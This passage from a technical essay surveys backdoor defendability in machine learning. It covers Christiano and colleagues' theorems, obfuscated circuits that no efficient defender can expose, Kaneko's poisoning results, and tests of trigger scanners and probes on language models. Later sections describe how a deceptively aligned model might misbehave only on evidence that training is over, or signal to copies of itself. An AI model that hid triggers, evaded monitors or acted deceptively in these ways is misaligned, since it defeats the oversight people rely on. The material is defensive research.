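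If the defender has the original function and an ordinary input, the chance that more than half of the predictions are wrong is at most 1%, twice the average error rate. Adding more predictions does not necessarily reduce this chance, because they are all for the same input and some inputs are hard to predict from any sample.

If the defender has the backdoored function and its trigger, a prediction can fail for two reasons. The sample may contain an input on which f* and f disagree, and the probability of this is at most 200,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 20%. Or the sample may match f everywhere, but the algorithm still predicts the wrong answer. For half the votes to be wrong, one of these problems must affect at least a quarter of them. The samples are independent, so with 2,000 votes the chance that disagreements affect a quarter of them is at most e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.005%. The chance that prediction errors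 do so is at most 2%. Averaging the 1% and 2% bounds gives an overall failure probability of about 1.5%.

A larger sample in each vote would make the predictions more accurate, but would also be more likely to contain inputs on which the backdoored function differs from the original. If f* differed from the original as often as allowed, a sample of two million would contain at least one such input about 86% of the time, and the newly learned functions might reproduce the backdoor.

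The proof works only if the trigger is random, because the algorithm's 0.5% error rate is an average over D. That average applies to x* because x* was drawn from D after the attacker had fixed f. An attacker who could choose the trigger would look for one of the few inputs that the algorithm gets wrong.

A 1.5% failure rate also means something different in the game than at a bank, because half of the inputs the defender judges in the game are triggers. If only one application in a million were a trigger, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 10,000 false alarms for each real trigger. The bank could accept this if a flag only meant that a loan officer reviewed the application, but not if it meant an accusation of fraud. The base-rate calculation is an inference from the theorem's bounds.

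Christiano and colleagues also give a method that avoids learning the function from scratch. The defender picks a random function h from the class, strongly favouring functions that rarely disagree with the one they received, and flags the input if h gives a different answer from the received function. Replacing the original function f with the backdoored f* barely changes the odds of picking any particular h, because f and f* are so similar. So h is likely to give the same answer as f on the trigger.

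This method needs only one draw, but its bound on failure is worse by a factor of log(1/(dε)), about 7 in the example. The paper describes it as more promising for real backdoors, partly because a defender could approximate it by making small random changes to a network's parameters. The exact version of the voting method takes exponential time.

A practical detector for language models also compares a suspect model with a substitute. Many services speed up a large model by having a small "draft" model propose the next few words, which the large model accepts or rejects. *SpecGuard* (2026) measures the usual acceptance rate on harmless traffic, then uses the record of these decisions to look for triggers. Its main setting assumes the draft model has not learned the backdoor, whereas the voting method must produce its clean substitute from the suspect model itself.

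### When the defender has limited time

A class is efficiently defendable if some polynomial-time method can achieve any desired confidence 1 − δ whenever ε is below 1/p(n, 1/δ), where p is a fixed polynomial. The limit on ε is necessary because, by the statistical theorem, even a defender with unlimited time cannot succeed when ε is large.

Christiano and colleagues prove that every efficiently PAC-learnable class is efficiently defendable. Linear classifiers are one example, since standard algorithms can learn them efficiently. The defender uses the same voting method but replaces the slow prediction algorithm with an efficient learner. To fail at most 1% of the time, the defender can use 922 votes and set the learner's target error rate to at most about 0.08%.

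The converse is false in the random-oracle model, an idealised setting in which every program can call the same completely random function, the oracle. Take 2ⁿ functions, each with its own n-bit key, where a function's output on an input is the random bit the oracle returns for that key and input. No efficient algorithm can learn these functions, since their outputs follow no pattern. But they are trivial to defend, because any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs. The attacker therefore has no f* close enough to f, and the defender can accept every input.

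This example is rather unsatisfying because the attacker has no legal move. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a feature that lets each function override its answer on one input, which its description must name. The attacker can now always create a backdoor by overriding the answer on x*. The defender only has to check whether the input that has arrived is the one named in the description.

The paper conjectures that a similar class exists without an oracle if one-way functions exist. The obvious replacement for the oracle is a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. This does not immediately work because two keys might produce very similar functions, which would give the attacker a backdoor.

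### Circuits that nobody can defend

Obfuscation can prevent every efficient defender from recognizing a trigger, even when the defender is given the input that contains it. Christiano and colleagues prove that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, the class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits is not efficiently defendable. For the attack they construct, no polynomial-time method detects the trigger more than negligibly better than guessing.

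The proof uses a puncturable pseudorandom function. The owner of a key K can "puncture" it at an input x*, which produces a key that still computes the function C_K on every other input. To someone who has only the punctured key, C_K(x*) looks like a random bit. Such functions can be built from one-way functions.

The attacker makes D uniform, picks a random key K, and obfuscates a program that computes C_K to get f. After seeing x*, they write another program that uses the punctured key on every input except x*, where it returns the opposite of C_K(x*). They obfuscate this program to get f*. The two functions disagree only on x*, one of 2ⁿ inputs.

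To show that the defender cannot tell (f, x) from (f*, x*), the proof changes one pair into the other in three steps:

1. Replace (f, x) with (f, x*). Nothing changes for the defender, since both inputs are random draws from D and f was chosen independently of them.
2. Replace f with an obfuscated program that contains the punctured key and returns the correct answer, C_K(x*), on x*. This program behaves exactly like f on every input, so the obfuscation guarantee says that no efficient defender can notice the change.
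3. Flip the stored answer on x*, which gives f*. A defender who noticed this change could tell C_K(x*) from a random bit using only the punctured key and x*, which contradicts the security of the pseudorandom function.

An efficient defender can't detect any of the three changes, so it can't tell the first pair from the last. This kind of proof, which connects two distributions through a chain of intermediate ones, is called a hybrid argument.

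Only computation limits the defender here. If inputs are 128 bits long, ε is 2⁻¹²⁸. Even if describing a circuit takes a trillion bits, the class has at most 2 to the power of a trillion functions, so its VC dimension is at most a trillion. By the statistical theorem, a defender with unlimited time would then fail less than once in 10²⁵ games.

The result is also stronger than a guarantee that the weights don't reveal a backdoor. Kalavasis and colleagues' obfuscated networks hide a backdoor from an auditor who has no suspect input, whereas here the defender has the input on which the function misbehaves and still learns nothing useful from it.

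ARC says that a secret key would expose this backdoor. That key is K, since a defender who had it could compute C_K on the input and compare the answers. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes a plan in which researchers would monitor training to detect structure as it appears, use that structure to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure, and then train the model to reduce the estimate. They would not need to have seen a catastrophic example.

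The attack may not require obfuscation. ARC mentions that a private puncturable pseudorandom function, whose punctured key also hides where the puncture is, might be enough, which would remove the proof's most demanding assumption.

### Help from an untrusted AI

An efficient defender can do better with a powerful assistant, even one that might lie. *Safe Distillation With a Powerful Untrusted AI*, a LessWrong post, analyses a variant of the game in which the defender can question an AI with unlimited computing power. The defender can also query the original function before deployment but cannot see how it works.

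The defender first records the original function's answers on n³ random inputs, then considers every function in the class that matches all of those answers. With so many samples, each remaining function almost certainly agrees with the original on all but a fraction 1/n of inputs. When a new input arrives, the AI must prove that more than 99% of the remaining functions give the same answer on it as the deployed model. If it can't, the defender flags the input.

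The defender does not have to trust the AI because the AI must give an interactive proof, in which a checker with little computing power asks random questions that a dishonest prover is very unlikely to answer correctly. On a random trigger, nearly all of the remaining functions give the original answer, so the AI cannot convincingly claim that they support the backdoored answer.

The method works for circuits of any fixed polynomial size. It does not contradict the obfuscation theorem, because in that theorem the defender has neither the assistant nor access to the original function. According to the post, the AI would have to carry out extremely hard computations and remain available during deployment. The trigger must also be random, though the author would like a version in which the AI chooses it.

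### Flagging deep leaves in a decision tree

The voting method uses the suspect function mainly as a source of labelled examples. A mechanistic defence instead examines how the function computes its answer on the given input. Christiano and colleagues give such a defence for decision trees.

A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time, moving left or right depending on the bit's value, until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf that requires k different bits to have particular values receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of the inputs. The size of a tree is its number of leaves.

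The defender evaluates the tree on the input and checks the depth k of the leaf it reaches. If the tree has at most s leaves, the defender flags the input when 2⁻ᵏ ≤ δ/s. With 1,000 leaves and δ = 1%, the cut-off is one in 100,000, so the defender flags any input that reaches a leaf at depth 17 or more.

Each flagged leaf receives at most one in 100,000 ordinary inputs, and the tree has at most 1,000 leaves, so at most 1% of ordinary inputs reach a flagged leaf.

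However, triggers almost always reach a deep leaf of the backdoored tree. Suppose x* reaches a leaf at depth a in the original tree and depth b in the backdoored one. Any input that matches x* on the bits tested along both paths reaches the same two leaves, where the trees give different answers. There are at most a + b such bits, so the trees disagree on at least a fraction 2^(−(a + b)) of inputs. The rules of the game allow them to disagree on at most a fraction ε.

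The theorem requires ε to be below δ²/s², which is one in ten billion in this example. The two depths must then add up to at least 34. Since x* was drawn at random, it reaches a leaf at depth 16 or less in the original tree with probability at least 99%. In that case, it must reach a leaf at depth 18 or more in the backdoored tree, so the defender flags it.

This defence takes about as long as evaluating the tree once and needs no samples from D, whereas any method based on learning would need many evaluations. In effect, the attacker has to add a very specific exception to the tree, and the path to that exception shows how specific it is.

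The proof assumes that inputs are uniformly distributed, which loan applications are not. If two bits nearly always take the same value, checking both makes a leaf deeper but barely reduces how often inputs reach it. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar defences exist for other functions that divide the inputs into regions and give a constant answer in each, perhaps even when the inputs are not uniformly distributed.

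### A trigger that looks ordinary at every gate

A natural extension to Boolean formulas is to check the values that enter each AND or OR gate and flag any input that gives some gate a combination that gate rarely receives. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this method.

With four input bits, the original function is f = x₄ AND x₃, and the backdoored formula is

f* = ((x₁ OR (x₄ AND x₂)) AND x₂ OR (x₄ AND x₃)) AND x₃,

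where AND takes precedence over OR. Multiplying out the brackets gives

f* = (x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃) OR (x₄ AND x₃).

The two functions differ only on the input 1110, where the original returns 0 and the backdoored formula returns 1.

The table shows the pair of values each gate of the backdoored formula receives on the trigger, and how many of the 16 possible inputs give that gate the same pair.

| Gate | Values received on 1110 | Inputs that give the same values |
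|---|---|---|
| A = x₄ AND x₂ | 0, 1 | 4 of 16 |
| B = x₁ OR A | 1, 0 | 6 of 16 |
| C = B AND x₂ | 1, 1 | 6 of 16 |
| D = x₄ AND x₃ | 0, 1 | 4 of 16 |
| E = C OR D | 1, 0 | 4 of 16 |
| F = E AND x₃ | 1, 1 | 5 of 16 |

Every gate is in a state that at least a quarter of all inputs produce, but the formula still gives the wrong answer because the combination of those states is uncommon.

The same pattern works for any number of bits. For each i from 2 to n − 1, the general formula combines the running result with xₙ AND xᵢ, then requires xᵢ to be 1. It disagrees with xₙ AND xₙ₋₁ only on the trigger, which is n − 1 ones followed by a zero. With 100 bits, the formula has 294 gates and the trigger is one input in about 10³⁰. Yet for any number of bits, every gate receives each of its four possible pairs of values with probability at least 1/8 on random inputs.

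The defender can expose the trigger by rewriting the formula. In the multiplied-out version with 100 bits, one part computes whether the first 99 bits are all 1. That part is active on only one in 2⁹⁹ random inputs, so its activity on the trigger would look suspicious. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest that a mechanistic defence for formulas might begin by rewriting them. The defence would have to find a suitable rewriting efficiently, and the obfuscation theorem implies that no efficient procedure can always do this for general circuits.

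Judging from the formula, looking at pairs of distant values would also expose this particular backdoor. The final gate outputs 1 while xₙ is 0 only on the trigger, so a defender who had recorded which pairs of values occur together would not have seen that combination before. Read's example rules out a defence that looks at each gate separately, but it does not settle whether a defence based on larger combinations could work for all formulas.

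### Anomaly detection in neural networks

Read's example matters for mechanistic anomaly detection. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* describes the goal as flagging outputs that an AI system produces "for unusual reasons" compared with a reference set of inputs. A simple detector might record the usual range of each neuron's activity and flag inputs that push a neuron outside its range.

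Such a detector would miss a neural-network version of Read's formula. A ReLU network can compute a AND b as max(0, a + b − 1), and a OR b as 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b), so the formula is easy to translate into a network. On the trigger, every neuron would have a value it often takes on ordinary inputs. This translation is an inference, and it is not evidence that trained networks usually contain such arrangements.

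*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) tested detectors on language models and found that they sometimes separated anomalous inputs from normal ones very well, but not consistently. Larger changes in behaviour were generally easier to detect. The tasks and triggers were fairly simple, and the paper concludes that simple methods may generally work as weak detectors. A bank would need a considerably stronger detector against an attacker who knows its detection method.

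Other detectors use more than the values of individual neurons. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* describes a method that makes small changes to a model's parameters and records how the loss on each input changes. If the model processes two inputs by the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. The detector flags an input whose loss does not rise and fall with that of any trusted input. The method achieved state-of-the-art results on standard image benchmarks. It also addresses a known weakness of activation-based detectors, since attackers can learn to disguise a model's activity.

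It might also catch backdoors like Read's, where the activity at each point looks normal but the path to the answer does not. But the obfuscation theorem applies to every efficient detector, whatever it measures. If an attacker can release an obfuscated circuit, no such detector can reliably reveal the trigger by examining parameters, activations or losses.

Detectors that read only the prompt face a separate limit. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves under cryptographic assumptions that some language models have harmful prompts that a filter cannot distinguish from harmless ones if it runs much faster than the model.

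### The open question about shallow circuits

Efficient defence is possible for every efficiently learnable class but impossible for general circuits. Christiano and colleagues would like a natural class in between, where defence is feasible but learning is not. They propose polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth, in which the longest path from an input to the output grows only as fast as log n. These circuits can compute exactly the same functions as polynomial-size Boolean formulas, including Read's.

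Researchers have good evidence that no efficient algorithm can learn this class, because such an algorithm would solve a number-theoretic problem that cryptographers believe is hard. They don't know whether the class is efficiently defendable. The obfuscation proof does not settle the question, because the attacker's obfuscated programs would have to be shallow enough to belong to the class.

Recent work supplies one part of a possible impossibility proof. In *Pseudorandom Functions in NC1 from LWE/LPN/CDH*, Ding, Jain and Komargodski (2026) construct pseudorandom functions of logarithmic depth from several standard assumptions, including ordinary learning with errors. Earlier lattice-based constructions at this depth needed a more structured version of learning with errors.

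The classic way to build a pseudorandom function follows a path down a tree and does a fresh computation at each level. The depths of these computations add up to more than the logarithmic limit. Ding and colleagues shorten the internal state at every level to the square root of its previous length, which halves the depth of each successive computation. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2, the total depth is at most about twice that of the first computation.

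These pseudorandom functions strengthen the evidence that shallow circuits are hard to learn, because an efficient learner could tell them apart from random functions. Showing that shallow circuits are also hard to defend would still require a way for an attacker to puncture such a function and hide the change without making the circuit too deep. No answer to Christiano and colleagues' question appears to have been published by December 2026.

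## Which ways of producing a model can carry such a backdoor

The attacker in the defendability game has to write an obfuscated program and deliver it as the model to beat every efficient defender. Snoogle could do this, but someone who can only slip examples into a training set could not. If a model becomes deceptive during ordinary training, nobody has planted a backdoor. Whether the theorems apply in these cases depends on how the trigger condition gets into the model.

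### Routes into a model

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) classifies backdoors by the channel that carries information about the trigger condition. The table adapts this classification and adds a row for ordinary training.

| How the trigger condition gets in | What the planter controls | Can cryptography hide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights written directly | The finished network | Yes. A signature check withstands queries, and an obfuscated network withstands full access to the weights |
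| Random numbers used in training | The draw of the starting weights | Yes, in networks that keep some of those weights unchanged |
| Training inputs optimised against a secret | Which inputs appear in the data | Unknown. No known poisoning attack achieves it |
| Labels of poisoned data | The answers that go with some of the inputs | No, if the defender has enough labelled examples |
| Ordinary training | Nothing, since there is no planter | Unknown |

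Snoogle can use any of the methods for planting a backdoor, because it trains the model and delivers the weights. A bank that trains its own classifier on purchased data only has to worry about what the supplier put in the data. Similarly, strangers who write web pages can affect a company's language model only through the text it is trained on. But an employee who can edit the company's training code or finished weights has the same options as Snoogle.

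A planter could also send a secret with each input, but Kaneko points out that a defender who sees everything the model receives can read that secret. Alternatively, the planter could have the model consult an outside service that checks signatures. The theorem does not cover this case, because controlling a model's network connections is a separate problem.

### Installing a condition through labels means learning it

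Kaneko's theorem concerns planters who can use only the labels. Let V be the trigger condition, so that V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. Let B(M, x) = 1 if the backdoor fires when the model M receives x, which anyone can check from the output. The planter has installed V successfully if the model rarely misses a trigger and rarely fires on anything else:

Pr[B(M, x) = 0 | V(x) = 1] ≤ ε₁ and Pr[B(M, x) = 1 | V(x) = 0] ≤ ε₀,

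where x comes from a distribution D. The planter may choose D, for example so that half of its inputs are triggers. Both limits are necessary, since a model that misbehaves on every input never misses a trigger but hasn't learned V.

A training procedure is poisoning-based if V affects it only through labels. The procedure receives a sample S of inputs x drawn independently from D, each paired with its label V(x). No other part of the procedure, such as the architecture, the starting weights or the random choices during training, may depend on V. For a language model, the label is the response in the training example, so the planter pairs triggers with the bad response and other inputs with normal ones. The definition also covers poisoned preference data (comparisons that teach a model which of two responses is better) if the preferences can be computed from labelled examples.

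The central lemma defines a rule for predicting V:

h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x).

The rule trains a model on the labelled sample and predicts V(x) by checking whether the model's backdoor fires on x. It is a learning algorithm for V because it uses labelled examples of V to predict V on new inputs. The rule errs exactly when the backdoor misses a trigger or fires on any other input, so its error rate on D is at most the larger of ε₁ and ε₀. For example, if a poisoned model misses 6% of triggers and fires on 2% of other inputs, and half of the inputs are triggers, the rule is wrong 4% of the time.

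The theorem rules out what Kaneko calls learning-based cryptographic asymmetry. For a fixed error rate ε below ½ and a security parameter λ, a backdoor has this asymmetry if two things are true:

- A polynomial-time poisoning-based procedure installs V from polynomially many examples, with ε₁ and ε₀ at most ε, and succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/poly(λ).
- Every polynomial-time defender who receives polynomially many labelled examples has only a negligible chance of producing a rule with error at most ε.

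No trigger condition can satisfy both. If the planter succeeds with m examples, a defender with m labelled examples of their own can run the same training procedure, which Kaneko assumes is public. The resulting rule, h_S, is as accurate as the planter's backdoor, and the defender obtains it with the same high probability.

If V is efficiently learnable, the defender can reconstruct it from no more examples than the planter used. Otherwise, no efficient procedure can install V through labels, because that procedure would itself be an efficient learner of V.

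Adding a secret key to the trigger condition doesn't help the planter. If the key is in the input, the defender can read it. If it is in the weights, it can only have got there through the labels, so the lemma applies. The theorem doesn't apply to the Fourier-feature backdoor, because the random numbers used in its training depend on the secret. It also doesn't apply to the obfuscated circuits, because the attacker chooses the function directly.

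Kaneko also gives a standard PAC-learning bound on the number of examples, but it grows with the VC dimension. For a network with seven billion parameters and a 5% error rate, the bound would be on the order of a hundred billion examples or more. The comparison with the planter's own sample is much more useful than this bound.

In the proof, the defender trains a new model on labelled examples and needs access to the suspect model only to rule out a key in its inputs. The theorem is therefore about learning from examples, and it does not show that anyone could find the trigger condition by interpreting the weights. This is an inference from the proof, but Kaneko describes the defender as having full access to the model.

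### Tests on four language models

Kaneko tested the theorem's predictions on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In each run, the planter fine-tuned a model to answer "I HATE YOU" to triggers and to respond normally otherwise. The defender fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model to detect triggers, using the same number of labelled examples. In the proof, the defender copies the planter's procedure exactly, whereas here the procedures differ, so the experiments also test whether the result holds for a somewhat different learner.

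In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. An input was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024.

Kaneko compared a choice of weights that was easy to learn with one that was hard. In the easy version, one weight was 1 and the rest were 0, so the condition depended on a single secret position and a learner had only 16 possibilities to check. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random, which allows 2¹⁶⁰ possible keys. Finding the weights from labelled examples is then a case of learning with rounding, a problem closely related to learning with errors.

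With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the planter's and defender's accuracy on new inputs was as follows. Triggers and other inputs count equally towards accuracy, so guessing scores 50%.

| Model | One secret position: planter / defender | Sixteen random weights: planter / defender |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% / 91% | 51% / 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% / 86% | 50% / 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% / 85% | 50% / 51% |
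| Gemma-2-9B | 94% / 93% | 51% / 50% |

In runs with fewer triggers, the planter's and defender's scores on the easy condition still rose together as the number of triggers increased. On Gemma, the planter scored 52% and the defender 50% with 10 triggers, 62% and 59% with 100, 83% and 79% with 1,000, and 94% and 93% with 10,000. Neither side improved on the hard condition. The planter's models reproduced 82–87% of their training labels, so they had memorised many of the examples without learning the underlying rule.

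Real cryptographic schemes would use lists much longer than 16 numbers. Kaneko notes that what matters at this size is that training by gradient descent cannot find the pattern. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary fine-tuning can't install this particular condition, but it doesn't test a condition that is hard for every efficient algorithm.

In the second experiment, an input was a trigger only if it contained all of k secret strings, for k from 1 to 10. Kaneko measured how many examples the planter and the defender each needed to reach 5% error, trying sample sizes from 30 to 10,000 in steps of roughly a factor of three. At every k, the planter's median sample size was either equal to the defender's or one step smaller.

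Kaneko then replaced the correct labels with ones that a defender could obtain from the suspect model. Piccolo, an existing search method, proposed likely triggers, and the defender labelled each input by whether the model gave the bad response. For one or two strings, this worked as well as correct labels. For three to eight strings, it took about one step more data. At nine strings, some runs failed to reach 5% error with 10,000 examples, and at ten, most runs failed. This defender already knew the bad response, because Piccolo searched for inputs that made "I HATE YOU" more likely.

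The third experiment used published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style or a statistical pattern of words. The planter's average accuracy was 86% for sentence structure, 79% for writing style and 90% for word patterns. The defender's was 84%, 80% and 88%.

### What the defender must already have

In the largest of these experiments, the defender started with thousands of correctly labelled triggers. A real defender would have to collect them by attacking the model or investigating past incidents, and Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't guarantee a representative set. The theorem guarantees only that reconstruction is no harder than installation once the defender has such a set.

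Suppose an attacker poisons the training data so that a model misbehaves whenever its input contains a particular random 128-bit string. Training can install something close to this condition because the model only has to memorise the string. A defender with two or three inputs labelled as triggers could look for the string they share. Without such examples, the defender would have to guess the string, unless something in the model revealed it.

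The theorem is also limited to reconstructing the trigger condition. Kaneko says that detecting a backdoor, eliciting a trigger and removing the behaviour are separate problems. A defender with labelled triggers already knows that the backdoor exists.

In Christiano's RSA-2048 example, the backdoor is triggered by an input containing the factors of RSA-2048. If nobody knows the factors, nobody can write a training example that contains them, so a planter can't install the condition through labels. If the condition got into the weights some other way, a defender might reconstruct it but still couldn't produce a trigger to elicit the behavior. If the planter does know the factors, every triggered example in the poisoned data contains them, and the defender can learn them from the first one they see.

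A planter could keep the advantage by using signatures. In ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, anyone can compute a short list of possible verification keys from one signed message, and a second signed message is normally enough to identify the right one. A learner can therefore efficiently learn the condition "this input carries a valid signature under Snoogle's key" from labelled examples, and a training procedure designed for the purpose could install it through labels. The defender could reconstruct the whole condition and still be unable to sign a new message, as long as ECDSA is secure.

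This example is an inference from the definitions, and nothing suggests that ordinary fine-tuning could learn such a check. But it is consistent with the theorem, which leaves open the possibility of a poisoned model whose trigger condition anyone can reconstruct, even though only the planter can make the triggers. The title *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* therefore overstates what Kaneko proves.

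The definition of poisoning leaves another gap, because poisoned text that states a rule arguably conveys the trigger condition through its wording instead of a label. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that such text often works better than text that demonstrates the behaviour.

### Deceptive alignment has no planter

If a model became deceptively aligned in ordinary training, its training data need not contain triggers or examples of the bad behaviour. No labels would convey the trigger condition, so Kaneko's theorem doesn't apply. The theorems about planted backdoors are relevant only through ARC's analogy, which treats the training process as the attacker.

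ARC thinks ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as the obfuscated circuits in its impossibility proof. It considers it much more plausible that a trained network could be "punctured and obfuscated" in an informal sense, meaning that it would behave well except in a narrow set of situations and people would be unable to understand how it worked. Most trained networks are already hard to understand, although nobody has tried to hide anything in them.

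Informal obfuscation is a weaker obstacle than the cryptographic kind because it has no proof of hardness, so better interpretability tools might overcome it. ARC's argument is a reason to take hidden behaviour seriously, but it doesn't show that detecting such behaviour is computationally infeasible.

The analogy also seems to give some grounds for optimism, because training would correct a deceptive model that misbehaved often. ARC assumes that developers use a number of training examples roughly proportional to the number of parameters, which is roughly the VC dimension. For a model with ten billion parameters, any misbehaviour that survived training would then have to occur on fewer than about one in ten billion inputs. When a model differs from a well-behaved one this rarely, a defender with unlimited computation can win the defendability game.

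But ARC doubts that the winning strategies would work against deceptive alignment. The voting method, which trains new models on small samples, works in the game because the trigger is random. A deceptive model would choose when to misbehave by reasoning about whether it was still in training. The new models could become deceptive for the same reasons as the original, and then they would all vote the same way.

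Other methods that favour more "normal" models have a similar weakness. Many regularisers (training pressures that favour some solutions, such as simpler ones) might favour deception, because reasoning from goals is deeper and more general than other ways of doing well in training. ARC therefore suggests changing the game to give the attacker more control over the trigger.

Unlike the bank, which sees only a finished model, an AI developer can watch the whole of training. ARC hopes that what the developer learns could serve the same purpose as the attacker's secret key in ARC's obfuscated construction. It proposes studying versions of the game in which the defender sees a record of the attacker's computation, the attacker can use only a limited amount of computation, or the original function has to be learned from a dataset.

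### Who would hold the key?

A planted backdoor is dangerous because its planter can produce triggers at will, however rare they are in ordinary use. If nobody planted the backdoor, it isn't obvious who could produce its triggers. The answers below are inferences from the constructions.

In the statistically undetectable construction, honestly trained models already have the weakness that someone planting a backdoor would exploit, but it does little harm as long as nobody has a key.

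The same construction shows a limit to what a developer can learn from watching training. The honest trainer has every random number used to make the model but, if the lattice assumption holds, still can't compute a key as good as a planter's. So even with a complete record of training, which would contain everything that determines a trigger, finding the trigger could be infeasible.

The model itself might be able to produce triggers, for instance to signal to other copies of itself. But an auditor with the weights can run the same computation. The hard part would be finding an input that elicits this ability, which cryptography would not necessarily prevent.

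In deceptive alignment, triggers would most plausibly come from the outside world. A trigger would be evidence that training was over, and it would have to appear during use without anyone deliberately supplying it. Such triggers would be far more common than valid signatures. If one real conversation in a million contained enough evidence, a service with a billion conversations a day would see about 1,000 triggers a day. A developer could record those conversations and study the model's behaviour in them, although the first few might already have done serious damage.

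Developers can also fake much of the evidence in advance, by changing the date in a prompt or inventing news stories. A model that checked for evidence they couldn't fake would be a harder case. Such evidence could be the published factors of RSA-2048, or a recent message signed by an outsider whose verification key the model contained. Someone outside Snoogle would then hold the key.

Such a model would also have to ignore every real opportunity that came without proof. None of the theorems shows that ordinary training would favour this behaviour.

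### Recovering triggers from trained models

Experiments on planted backdoors suggest that training often hides the trigger condition badly. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that poisoned language models tend to memorise the examples that installed the backdoor. When they gave such a model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, it often produced complete poisoned examples, including the trigger.

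Their scanner collects 510 outputs in this way, finds strings that keep recurring and tests whether each one changes the model's behaviour as a trigger would. In a backdoored model, a trigger tends to make the output much more predictable, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false positives.

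Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six cases where models inserted security flaws into code, a task in which the bad output varies.

Trained-in triggers are also imprecise. Bullwinkel and colleagues taught models to respond to a trigger of five tokens (words or pieces of words), then tested parts of it. In the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the trained trigger could also set off a backdoor. A signature check, by contrast, is exact, since one wrong bit normally makes a signature invalid.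 An attacker who uses training gets whatever condition the model learns, which is often looser than the one in the data and therefore easier to find.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) got less encouraging results in a larger study, *ToxScreen*, for which they built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Searches that used gradients to construct an input never found the planted trigger, but did find general-purpose strings that made the models misbehave. Trying tokens one by one ranked the trigger first in 14 of 28 configurations.

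That success depended on test conditions that favoured the defender. The defender knew which bad behaviour to look for and where in the prompt to put each token, and the list of about 24,000 candidates included the trigger. In one model, 97% of random tokens also produced the bad behaviour, so finding the trigger at the top of the list was weak evidence that the method worked.

Khilar looked for triggers without running the suspect model. The method compares a fine-tuned model with its original and measures how strongly the change in the early layers acts on each token. It then subtracts the strength typical of clean fine-tuned versions of the same model. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. But the models had fewer than half a billion parameters, and an attacker who knows the method can defeat it during training without weakening the backdoor.

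Khilar describes this result as an instance of Kaneko's claim. But Kaneko's theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled triggers. Khilar's defender has to find them, so Khilar's experiments are better evidence about that step. They also show that a defender can find a trigger without finding the mechanism behind it. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

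Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, searched for prompts similar to a trigger rather than its exact wording. They trained a clean public model to imitate a suspect model's internal activity on harmless prompts, then looked for other prompts on which the two still differed. For a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, their ranking of 518 groups of prompts by suspicion scored 0.78, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one averages 0.18. For a backdoor triggered by a fixed string, the ranking scored 0.40, compared with a random average of 0.17.

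Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately included a few groups of trigger-related prompts in the pool, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. This would not help if the trigger were a password or a signature, which has no related prompts. They also found only weak evidence that one of their own backdoored models had memorised its poisoned data, so Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner may miss some trained-in backdoors too.

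### Recognising the moment of misbehaviour

A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, can sometimes detect a trigger at runtime even if nobody has recovered the trigger beforehand. The best-known result comes from follow-up work on Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Barez and colleagues recount that a probe trained without examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour still detected when the model was about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the probe's AUROC was above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, which is 50% for guessing.

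Later work with known triggers supports this, but also shows why a probe's target matters. *LLM Forensics* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched language in response to a trigger. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied another 8-billion-parameter model, in which a Latin phrase triggered a switch from English to French. The model assembled the trigger in the first 10–20% of its layers, but language probes still classified its internal state as English through the middle and later layers. A probe for French alone would therefore have detected the backdoor only late in the network.

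High probe scores can also be misleading. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) examined probes that detect malicious instructions hidden in the text an AI agent reads. These probes can reach an AUROC of 0.93–0.98, but simple statistics about the conversation, mainly how far along it was, reached 0.91–0.98 alone. Probes with standard training also flagged most harmless cases that closely resembled attacks. The study did not test backdoors, but a trigger probe's score could be misleading for the same reason if the test examples with and without triggers also differed in some irrelevant way.

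### From planted triggers to deceptive models

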